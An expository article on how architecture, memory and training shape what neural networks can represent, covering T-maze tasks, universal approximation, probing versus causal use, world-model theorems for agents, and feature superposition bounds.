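# How designers shape what AI systems can represent, and how far this determines what they can do

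## What representation, capacity and ability mean

In machine learning, a representation is an internal state of a system, or a pattern of states, that carries information about something and that later computation can use. A system can act only on distinctions it represents, so designers have good reason to care which distinctions it represents. They influence this by choosing how large a model is, how many steps it computes, how much it can remember, and what objective and data it trains on. They may want to support an ability, such as planning a route, or prevent one, such as helping to make weapons. How far these choices determine what a system can do is disputed, partly because people often confuse different meanings of "can".

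### An agent and two doors

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor that ends in two doors, and a sign at the entrance shows which one is locked. Further on, the agent can't see the sign, every stretch of corridor looks the same, and at the end it gets only one try. To do better than chance, it must then have some internal state that depends on what the sign showed. This could be a single number that represents which door is locked, positive for the left door and negative for the right.

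Researchers use a similar task, the T-maze, which Bakker introduced in 2001. In the version in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), the agent learns on the first square whether the reward lies up or down, walks a hallway that gives no further hint, and then turns. A correct turn earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.1. An agent that forgets the cue averages 1.95 points, compared with 4 for one that remembers it. In similar simulations in *More Than Irrational* (2025), an agent with no memory learned to guess at random and did not go to look at the cue, since looking would have gained it nothing.

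Information theory can measure exactly how much information the agent must carry. The information that a variable X carries about a variable Y is the drop in uncertainty about Y once X is known, or I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely doors give one bit of uncertainty, and a perfect memory removes all of it, so it carries one bit. With R equally likely cues, it carries log₂ R bits. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) tested this on agents that learned a T-maze by imitating an expert. Most of the successful agents held exactly log₂ R bits along the corridor, but a few held up to half a bit more than a one-bit cue required.

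Carrying information is a very loose standard for representation, though. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, but few people would call it a representation of excitement. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the meanings of the word across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science by how much they demand: that a state carries information, that the information is relevant and in a format later processing could exploit, or that the system does exploit it. Their example of the wrong format is the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but need a lot more processing before that identity is easy to read off. The definition at the head of this section requires a usable format but not actual use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, has a more demanding notion, which also requires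 the state to play a causal role in robust behaviour. That requirement has some merit, but including use in the definition makes it awkward to ask whether a system uses what it represents, which is worth asking.

A feature is one property of the input that a network represents, such as the left door being locked or the colour of the corridor walls. Usage varies, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to the geometric structure inside the network that corresponds to the property, and requires that structure to affect behaviour.

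An ability is reliable success on a stated class of tasks, including cases that training did not contain. The guessing agent lacks the ability because it opens the right door only half the time. Whether an agent that succeeds only in corridors ten squares long has the ability depends on whether the stated class includes longer ones. Average scores can hide unreliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an invented model that attempts ten tasks four times each. In a baseline setting, it solves nine tasks every time and the tenth never. If it solves six tasks every time and the other four never in another setting, it can no longer solve three of the original nine. If it instead solves each of the nine on some attempts but not all four, it can still solve them all, but not reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly distinguishes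 lucky guesses from tasks that a model solves reliably within a fixed computing budget.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplying and adding. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training adjusts them. A layer is one stage of the computation, which takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list is an activation vector. Its length is the layer's width, and the number of successive layers is the network's depth. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer, so adding depth would not expand what the network can compute.

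An activation vector with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. A feature often corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

Gradient descent is the usual training method. It starts from random weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter a measure of error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this, often millions of times. Training produces whatever representations help to lower the error, and nobody writes them in by hand.

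Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector that encodes both the token and its position. Each layer then does two things. Attention lets every position gather information from others: it compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors elsewhere, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of a further set of vectors, the "values". A small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector instead of replacing it:

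vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is called the residual stream. Barez and colleagues describe it as a shared communication channel that earlier parts of the model write to and later parts read from. Its fixed width limits what one layer can pass to the next at a given position.

In the door task, a network's architecture affects what it has to remember. A transformer with the whole walk in its input can use attention to retrieve what the sign said at the last moment. A recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory token by token, has to keep that bit in memory all the way down the corridor.

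### Expressible, learnable, used

A function or representation is expressible if the architecture computes it under at least one setting of the weights. It is learnable if training also reaches such a setting with feasible amounts of data and computation. A representation can be expressible without being learnable, and learnable without the trained system relying on it in its behaviour.

The best-known result about expressibility is the universal approximation theorem. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved a general version in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. Informally, a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region of inputs to within any tolerance, however small, if the layer has enough units.

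This does not settle what networks can represent, and a simple construction in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows why. Suppose the target function has one input between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than some rate ρ. To get within ε of the target, the construction cuts the interval into pieces of length ε/ρ. At each boundary it places a unit that switches from 0 to 1 as the input passes, weighted by the change in the target since the previous boundary. The sum is a staircase that follows the target and takes about ρ/ε units. The network is in effect a lookup table, and the same approach with d inputs needs about (ρ/ε)^d boxes. If ρ/ε is 10, one input needs ten pieces and ten inputs need ten billion.

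Zhao points out that this growth comes from the functions themselves rather than the proof, since a function that is merely continuous can do something different in every box. A network can need far fewer hidden units if the target function has more structure. For functions with limited high-frequency content, in a sense that Barron made precise in 1993, k hidden units reduce the average squared error in proportion to 1/k, without a grid. The size of the network needed therefore depends on the target, and the theorem does not specify it. Hornik and his co-authors acknowledged at the time that their results "do not address the issue of how many units are needed".

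The theorem also does not establish how much data training would need. A classical measure relevant to this question is the VC dimension of a family of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, performance on the training data is guaranteed to be a fair guide to performance on new data, given enough examples. But good accuracy on almost all functions requires a high VC dimension, according to *Approximation and Learnability Via Networks with Finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (2025), so the capacity to approximate almost any function conflicts with learning from few examples. This conflict is real but easy to overstate, because very large networks often fit their training data exactly and still do well on new cases.

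The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights. Hornik and colleagues concluded that failures in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. The door agent without memory fails for the third reason. Its view at the end of the corridor is the same in both cases, but the left door is correct half the time and the right door the other half. Making the network wider won't help, because no function maps that view to the correct door.

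Learnability needs separate evidence, and theorists have produced less of it. Theory about transformers concentrates on what their weights can encode, and *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) describes much of that work as "largely detached from learnability". Results about training are mixed. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that two-layer transformers trained with an idealised form of gradient descent learn depth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections, and that what they learn generalises to graphs not seen in training.

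A negative case is a version of the door task in which a bell rings occasionally and each ring swaps which door is locked. The answer then depends on whether the number of rings is odd or even, a function called PARITY. A recurrent agent could handle this by flipping one stored bit at each ring. For transformers, *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) offers a proof that PARITY is unlearnable once inputs are long enough. The argument is that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many inputs on which changing any one symbol leaves the output unchanged. PARITY has no such inputs, because changing one symbol always reverses the answer.

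Even the plain T-maze task gets harder to learn in ways that what a model can express does not predict. One bit of memory is enough however long the corridor is, but *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* reports that training was harder with larger cues and longer corridors. The pattern for one-bit cues was irregular.

Of the three, use is the easiest to assume without evidence. Researchers usually look for representations with a probe, a simple model trained to read a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the stored bit in the door agent and checking whether it turns the other way.

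In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it judged statements true or false under an instruction to answer wrongly. They split the model's activations into 16,384 candidate features and ranked these by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The flips were overwhelmingly from "True" to "False", so removing features changed the answers without making the model more honest.

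The mismatch can also run in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, parts of the final layer hold a readable count that doesn't affect the output, while parts of the middle layers affect the output even though probes read the count from them poorly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could read many task variables in a reasoning model that solves Sudoku and mazes, but deleting the corresponding directions often had about as little effect as deleting random ones. Such a null result is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues caution that an identified direction may be only one of several places where a network encodes a concept, so the model might fall back on another.

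### What can run out

Representational capacity is how much an architecture can represent, and it has no single unit. A claim that one model has more capacity than another means little without a stated measure, because at least four different things can limit what a model can represent.

Capacity depends partly on the number of dimensions. A vector of d numbers has room for d directions at right angles to each other, and features on these directions can vary without disturbing one another. Additional features can fit only if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition and which causes some interference.

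The number of bits is a separate limit. A single real number could in theory store a whole library, but a computer gives it perhaps 16 bits, and noise may leave fewer of them usable. Even with enough bits, the information may not be in a convenient format. For example, one number with four levels can record which of four doors is locked, but no single threshold on that number picks out the second door, because there are levels on both sides. Precision also limits computation. Attention that spreads evenly over n tokens gives each a share of 1/n, and as n grows, that share eventually becomes too small to represent with a fixed number of bits.

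The number of sequential steps also limits what a network can compute. A layer can do many computations at once, but it cannot use a result that a later layer has yet to compute. With two doors and identical bells, the agent can count the rings in any order, but with five doors and bells that each rearrange the locks differently, the order matters and a count is not enough. An architecture with a fixed number of layers may then have too few steps for longer walks, a limit that the theory of circuits addresses. The universal approximation theorem does not rule out this limit, because it allows a different network for each input size, whereas a transformer has to handle inputs of every length with one set of weights.

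Finally, memory is what a system can carry from one moment to a later one. A recurrent layer has a store of fixed size. A transformer keeps vectors for all the earlier tokens in its context window, so its store grows with the input until the window is full. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window's limit.

To some extent, a system can make up for a shortage of one resource by using more of another. When the simulated agents in *More Than Irrational* had a 40% chance of losing their memory, they learned to look at the cue for longer, and at 70% they learned to go back and check it again. Language models can do something similar with chain-of-thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The model takes each new token back in as input, which gives it another pass through its layers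 and a written record of its work so far. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with chain-of-thought are strictly more powerful than those without it, and that the size of the gain depends on how many intermediate tokens they may write.

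## What an ability requires an agent to represent

The agent in the corridor has to remember one bit, because without it the agent could only guess. It is less obvious what an agent has to represent to reach many different goals. Brooks, a roboticist, held that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit model of the world, while Conant and Ashby, who worked on control theory, held that a model is necessary. Here, a world model means information sufficient to predict how the environment responds to actions. Usage varies, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can contain a world model implicitly. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action, given its goal and what it has observed so far.

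### Brooks's robots and the good regulator

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described mobile robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices. Each robot ran simple processes in parallel, and each process connected sensing directly to action. No central part described the scene for a planner. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look at an obstacle whenever it needs to gains little from a stored map of it.

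Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, had reached the opposite conclusion two decades earlier. In their set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if the entropy of the outcome, its uncertainty in bits, is as low as possible. Suppose a successful regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that it was already minimal. So all the actions that the regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. This leaves a function from states of the system to actions, which Conant and Ashby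 call a model of the system.

The proof establishes much less than the paper's title claims. Conant and Ashby point out that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, if it is more complicated than it needs to be. The bigger problem is that their definition of "model" is very weak. For example, a regulator might control the flow through a pipe with a valve. If it keeps the valve shut whatever the pressure upstream, the flow is always zero and so is its entropy, and the function that sends every pressure to "shut" counts as a model of the pressure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the supposed model can be a constant. Entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a regulator that always produces the same bad outcome would get a perfect score. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) dismisses the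 theorem as not immediately useful for neural networks, partly because its premises are so unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement that covers more cases. They call an agent a good regulator if there is at least one combined starting state from which the agent and its environment stay within an acceptable range forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as sensory input arrives. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choices. The theorem is therefore compatible with robots like Brooks's, and a designer can learn little from it about what a particular agent has to know.

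### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion because they assume a stronger ability. Their environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that doesn't change over time. The agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. For example, a door with a worn latch might open on a fraction P of pushes and then swing shut again.

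The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can be a sequence of these, or a choice between several sequences. A maintenance robot might have the goal of either carrying out a repair step by step or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 54% of the time on a goal that a perfect agent would reach 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

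|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or how it was trained, though it does assume that the agent never randomises.

The method is to give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways and observe which it tries. In the door example, the agent can press a red button and then push the door m times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a green button first, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. After that, it can only keep returning to the door and pushing, so its chance of success depends on which button it pressed. Green is the better choice when k is small, and red is better when k is close to m. As k increases, a competent agent switches from green to red near the median number of openings, which is about P × m, so dividing the switching point by m gives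 an estimate of P, the probability that a push opens the door.

With 25 pushes and a door that opens half the time, the goal has depth 51, because the button is one sub-goal and each push adds two, one for pushing the door and one for the result. At k = 11, pressing red succeeds 35% of the time and pressing green 65%. An agent with δ = 0.1 must have at least 90% of the best possible chance of success, so it must press green. At k = 12 the chances are equal and it can press either, and at k = 13 it must press red. The first red choice comes at 12 or 13, so the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

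The general bound for this case is √(0.5 / (50 × 0.9)), or about 0.105. It is looser than the direct calculation because it has to hold for all values of P, n and δ. Counting how often the door opens in 25 pushes would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.1, so the agent's choices are guaranteed to be about as informative as those 25 observations.

Greater depth can make up for lower reliability. With δ = 0.9, the agent only has to achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, and the bound at depth 51 rises to 0.32. At depth 451 it falls back to 0.105. An agent that often fails at very long tasks must therefore still have accurate information about its environment if it meets this standard on all of them.

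Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then used a simplified version of the method to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For queries up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. For the agents with the least training, going from depth 10 to depth 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because the agents had the probabilities wrong. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works. But all the agents planned with explicit world models, so it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model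 would acquire one.

### What competence leaves open

An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need to know the transition probabilities. To open the door in the next step, it needs to know only whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It should push if pushing has a 90% chance of working and pulling 80%, and also if the chances are 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind are consistent with any value of any single transition probability. A robot that reacts to whatever is in front of it is close to this case, so Brooks's robots are compatible with the theorem.

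An agent can also fail to learn rare transitions. If the door opens on one push in a thousand, the error bound at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 is 0.0067, more than six times the probability itself. In the 25-push bets, a perfect agent makes the same choices whenever the probability P that a push opens the door is below about 2.7%, because the door will probably stay shut for all 25 pushes. It can make those choices without distinguishing a rare event from an impossible one.

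The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent stores the probabilities in a separate module. The information only has to be in the policy as a whole, so a giant table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. This is a weaker requirement than representing the probabilities in a format that later computation can use. Such a table is hardly practical for a broad agent, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes (2026) calculates in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. An agent that handles all of them presumably works out its choices from something more compact, but this is a plausible inference and not part of the proof. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that an agent uses the information, for instance to plan.

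Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent must learn a causal model to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. Reaching new goals in an unchanged environment requires less knowledge. If two parts of the state tend to change together, the agent can plan from the transition probabilities without knowing which part affects the other.

The least realistic assumption is probably that a single failure rate applies to every goal, since real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore constructs a separate set of goals for each transition, so that competence on one set supports a guarantee about only that transition.

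### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise, if δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the red and green buttons would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices would reveal nothing about the door. The bound is also weaker for agents that randomise. For a door that opens half the time, with 25 pushes and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for agents that don't.

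He also extends it to environments that the agent sees only partly, or not at all. The proof works because the goals refer to the true state of the environment and have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door as many times as it needs to. The only decision that matters is which button to press first, and the right choice still depends on P. An agent could complete such a goal without knowing that it had. The result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. For example, if all states look alike, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. The extension is correct, but it shows little about what an agent must know about hidden states to find its way around.

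A third result in the same paper requires less generality. The agent only needs to handle goals with two alternatives, such as having the door open r times in a row or stay shut s times in a row. If δ is below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) drops the requirement that the agent do well on every goal and assumes only that its regret is low on average over a stated distribution of tasks. Regret is the gap between the agent's chance of success and the best achievable chance. Nayebi's selection theorems, which infer an agent's internal structure from its performance, cover agents that randomise.

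Each task can be turned into a bet on whether some event will happen. If the event has a 75% chance, an agent that bets the wrong way 15% of the time has a regret of 0.1, meaning it wins 10% less often than an agent that always bets the right way. If the chance is 51%, an agent that always bets the wrong way has a regret of only 0.04. To keep its average regret low, an agent must therefore get the bets right when one outcome is much more likely, but it can get them wrong when the odds are nearly even.

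In a fully observed environment, Nayebi uses such bets to recover the transition probabilities. His bound on the average error has one term that shrinks as 1/√n and another that is somewhat larger than the average regret. Longer goals reduce the first term but not the second, so a designer who knows only an agent's average performance gets a weaker guarantee, however long the goals are.

The same approach shows what an agent has to remember when it cannot see the whole state. Nayebi generalises the corridor example to agents whose memory merges histories that require opposite, confident bets, such as walks that began with different signs. These agents incur regret in proportion to how often their tasks test the difference.

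These simple bets show only whether the agent acts as if an event is more or less likely than not. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the probabilities differ but the best bets are always the same, so no number of these bets could distinguish them. Letting the agent choose between the event and a lottery with known odds solves this problem. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds, a perfect agent's choices give each probability with a typical error of at most 0.05.

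Nayebi shows that transition probabilities do not in general determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose pushing and pulling each open a door half the time. An agent can know both probabilities exactly and still be unable to tell whether pulling would have worked on an occasion when pushing failed.

No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that none of its goals test. Competence also doesn't determine how the agent stores what it needs. If two agents do nearly perfectly on the same tasks and keep no unnecessary distinctions, their memories must be identical except for the labels, which are arbitrary. Researchers have found beliefs about hidden states laid out geometrically in the activations of small transformers, a layout that these theorems neither predict nor rule out.

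### Ability without the knowledge

Within their assumptions, the theorems rule out an agent that is good at reaching a broad range of goals in an environment but doesn't know how that environment responds to its actions. Suppose a designer keeps an agent from learning whether the door opens on 45% or 55% of pushes, and the agent has to bet on whether it will open. The agent will make the same bet in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Its shortfall in that case grows as the goal gets longer. If the bet is on a single push, it wins 45% of the time where an informed agent would win 55%, which is 18% less often. If the bet is on whether the door opens more than 12 times in 25 pushes, it wins 31% of the time where an informed agent would win 69%, which is 56% less often.

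A designer who wants to withhold the knowledge therefore has to narrow the ability, by limiting either how far ahead the agent can plan or which goals it handles well. Restricting the training tasks may not achieve this. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small set of simple goals, and that an agent competent at these has enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. Tasks that look harmless individually could give an agent the information it needs for a task the designer meant to exclude, although the agent would still have to do the planning. Poor performance is also weak evidence of ignorance, because an agent may know the probabilities but plan badly.

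Designers have more freedom to withhold knowledge that ordinary goals hardly depend on, such as knowledge of rare transitions or of parts of the environment that no task involves. Developers remove specialised material from training data to keep models from helping with weapons, and the theorems give no reason to think that this must damage general ability.

They also concern what an agent has to know at the outset, because the decisive bet comes with its first action, before it can try the door. Many real tasks allow some exploration first. If this one did, an agent that started out ignorant could learn how often the door opens and then do well. A designer would then have to control what the agent can find out while it works, as well as what it learns in training.

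## How many features fit in one activation vector

Superposition lets a layer 1,000 wide represent far more than 1,000 features, though the features interfere with each other somewhat. How many more depends on how many features are active at once and on how the next layer reads them. Making layers narrower therefore limits what a network represents less directly than it might seem to.

### Interference between overlapping directions

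The usual model treats the activation vector h as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Here h has d dimensions, and the number of features m is larger than d. The value of feature i on the current input is fᵢ, and its direction wᵢ is a vector of length 1. One feature might be that a text is in French, and another that it mentions a dog. A feature is inactive when its value is zero. According to the linear representation hypothesis, real networks work roughly like this. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a formal version, which adds the conditions that only a few features are active on any input and that the directions are arranged so that h determines those few values.

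The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ, which measures how far h extends in that direction:

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + the sum of fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) over all other features j

The first term is the correct value, and the rest is interference. Each other active feature j adds its value times the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ, which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles.

Welch proved in 1974 that some pair of directions must overlap, in absolute value, by at least

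√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this comes to about 0.03, so the directions can be within two degrees of a right angle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a short derivation. The overlaps form an m × m table, with each direction's overlap of 1 with itself on the diagonal. Because the vectors have only d dimensions, the squared entries must add up to at least m²/d, which is 100,000 here. The diagonal accounts for 10,000, which leaves at least 90,000 for the other 100 million or so entries. Their average square is therefore at least 0.0009, and its square root is 0.03.

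A million features in the same 1,000 dimensions would raise the bound only to 0.032. Random directions typically overlap by about this much, although the largest overlap among 10,000 of them would be about 0.18. Reading feature i along a direction other than wᵢ can reduce interference, but *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the same bound applies to the average squared interference of any linear readout that responds with exactly 1 to its own feature. The paper also finds that random directions reach this bound almost exactly, so a trained network that comes close to it has not necessarily learned an efficient arrangement.

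An overlap between two features interferes with reading one only when the other is active. Suppose every overlap is 0.03 and the active features have values of 1 or −1 at random. With ten others active, the interference is typically about 0.03 × √10, or 0.09, which is small next to a signal of 1. With all 10,000 active, it is typically about 3, which is larger than the signal. Sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once, therefore makes superposition practical.

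There is some evidence that language models are sparse in this sense. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The largest had 34 million directions, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. These numbers don't measure how many features the model itself has. Training penalised active directions, so some of the sparsity comes from the method. Also, 65% of the directions in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

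### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to solve exactly. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has to store both in one number, h. It gives them opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂.

One decoder estimates f₁ as h with negative values replaced by zero, and f₂ as −h with the same replacement. This replacement is called a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and the decoder returns 1 and 0. If only the second is active, h is −1 and it returns 0 and 1. It fails only when both are active, because they cancel and h is 0, just as if neither were active. This happens with probability p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of variance that the decoder explains is

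R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

Recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer. R² is 0.89 when each feature is active 10% of the time and 0.99 when each is active 1% of the time.

The best linear decoder explains exactly half the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. Half of the variation in h comes from the other feature, and a linear decoder cannot respond to positive values of h while ignoring negative ones. A researcher using linear regression on h would conclude that it represents each feature poorly, even though a single ReLU recovers both.

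The nonlinear decoder can't recover information that the vector has lost, though. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three features perfectly if only one is active at a time. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can tell this from an input where none is active.

### The width that different decoders need

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of linear readouts to recover every feature with an error below ε, whichever k of the m features are active. If every pair of feature directions overlaps by less than ε/k, the total interference from k features is below ε even when it all has the same sign. Random directions have overlaps this small when the width is proportional to (k/ε)² log m.

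Garg and colleagues also prove that no other arrangement does much better. If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument shows that at least 2k other features each interfere this much with some single readout. At least k of these push the readout in the same direction, so an input with those k active gives an error above ε. The required width is of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), nearly quadratic in k. For features that are either present or absent, adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't change this. The ReLU decoder for two features meets a lower standard, since it may fail whenever both are active.

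At this width, readout fails only for unlucky combinations of active features. Usually some interference is positive and some negative, so it partly cancels and the total grows with √k rather than k. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that when feature directions are random, a width proportional to k log m is enough to read any one combination correctly with high probability.

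Sparse optimisation instead searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed h. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that this method recovers every combination exactly at a width of order k log(m/k) if the directions meet certain conditions, which random directions usually do.

The table applies these formulas to a million features, with a permitted error ε of 0.5 and a failure probability δ of 1%. The widths are sufficient but not the smallest possible, and C is a constant whose value the theory does not determine.

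| Decoder | Which inputs it covers | Sufficient width | 10 active | 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear readouts | Every combination | (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) | 25,800 | 2.6 million |
| Fixed linear readouts | Any one combination, with high probability | (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) | 1,530 | 15,300 |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | C k ln(m/k) | 115 C | 920 C |

With 100 active features, guaranteeing recovery of every combination takes more dimensions than there are features, so superposition would save nothing. A network that only has to work on typical inputs can be far narrower. The Welch bound is not in the table because it limits the overlap between directions but does not by itself determine whether a decoder can recover the features.

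Sparse optimisation takes many steps, so a single layer can't carry it out in general. Vompa points out that transformers can run such iterative methods, and could therefore pack features more densely than a linear readout can decode. Whether trained models do this is unknown, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a failed linear probe as proof that a feature is absent.

### Storing features and computing new ones

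A layer usually has to compute new features as well as pass on old ones. For example, it might need to compute whether a text is both in French and about a dog, which is the AND of two features. The obvious method uses one neuron for each pair of features. The neuron adds the two values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so computing every AND this way takes 499,500 neurons.

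*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes the ANDs of pairs of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and activates if at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, a linear readout averages the activations of all the neurons that receive both features. Other features can also activate these neurons, but this is rare when few features are active, and averaging keeps the error small.

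If each input feature has its own dimension, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the paper's theorem gives a width of roughly √m, ignoring logarithmic factors, although its abstract states a weaker m^(2/3). These results describe very large m, and the savings are smaller at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor log⁸ m in the first result is about 25 billion for a million features. There are 500 billion pairs of features, so the saving would be about twentyfold even if the hidden constant were 1.

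Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a lower bound on network width in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider an architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, given the right weights. There are at least m′! such lists, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, or about m′ log m′. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits, which would fill a square matrix of about 1,520 rows and columns at 8 bits per weight. In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight needs a width of at least order √(m′ log m′). The bound has the same form if the network may err on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, provided that share is less than half.

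Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. It needs about √m′ log m′ neurons when at most two inputs are active. Its answers are exact, and errors don't build up when several such networks run in sequence. Storing m′ features takes a width of only order log m′ if few are active at once. A layer of width d can therefore store a number of features that grows exponentially with d, but an architecture of that width can compute only about d²/log d freely chosen features.

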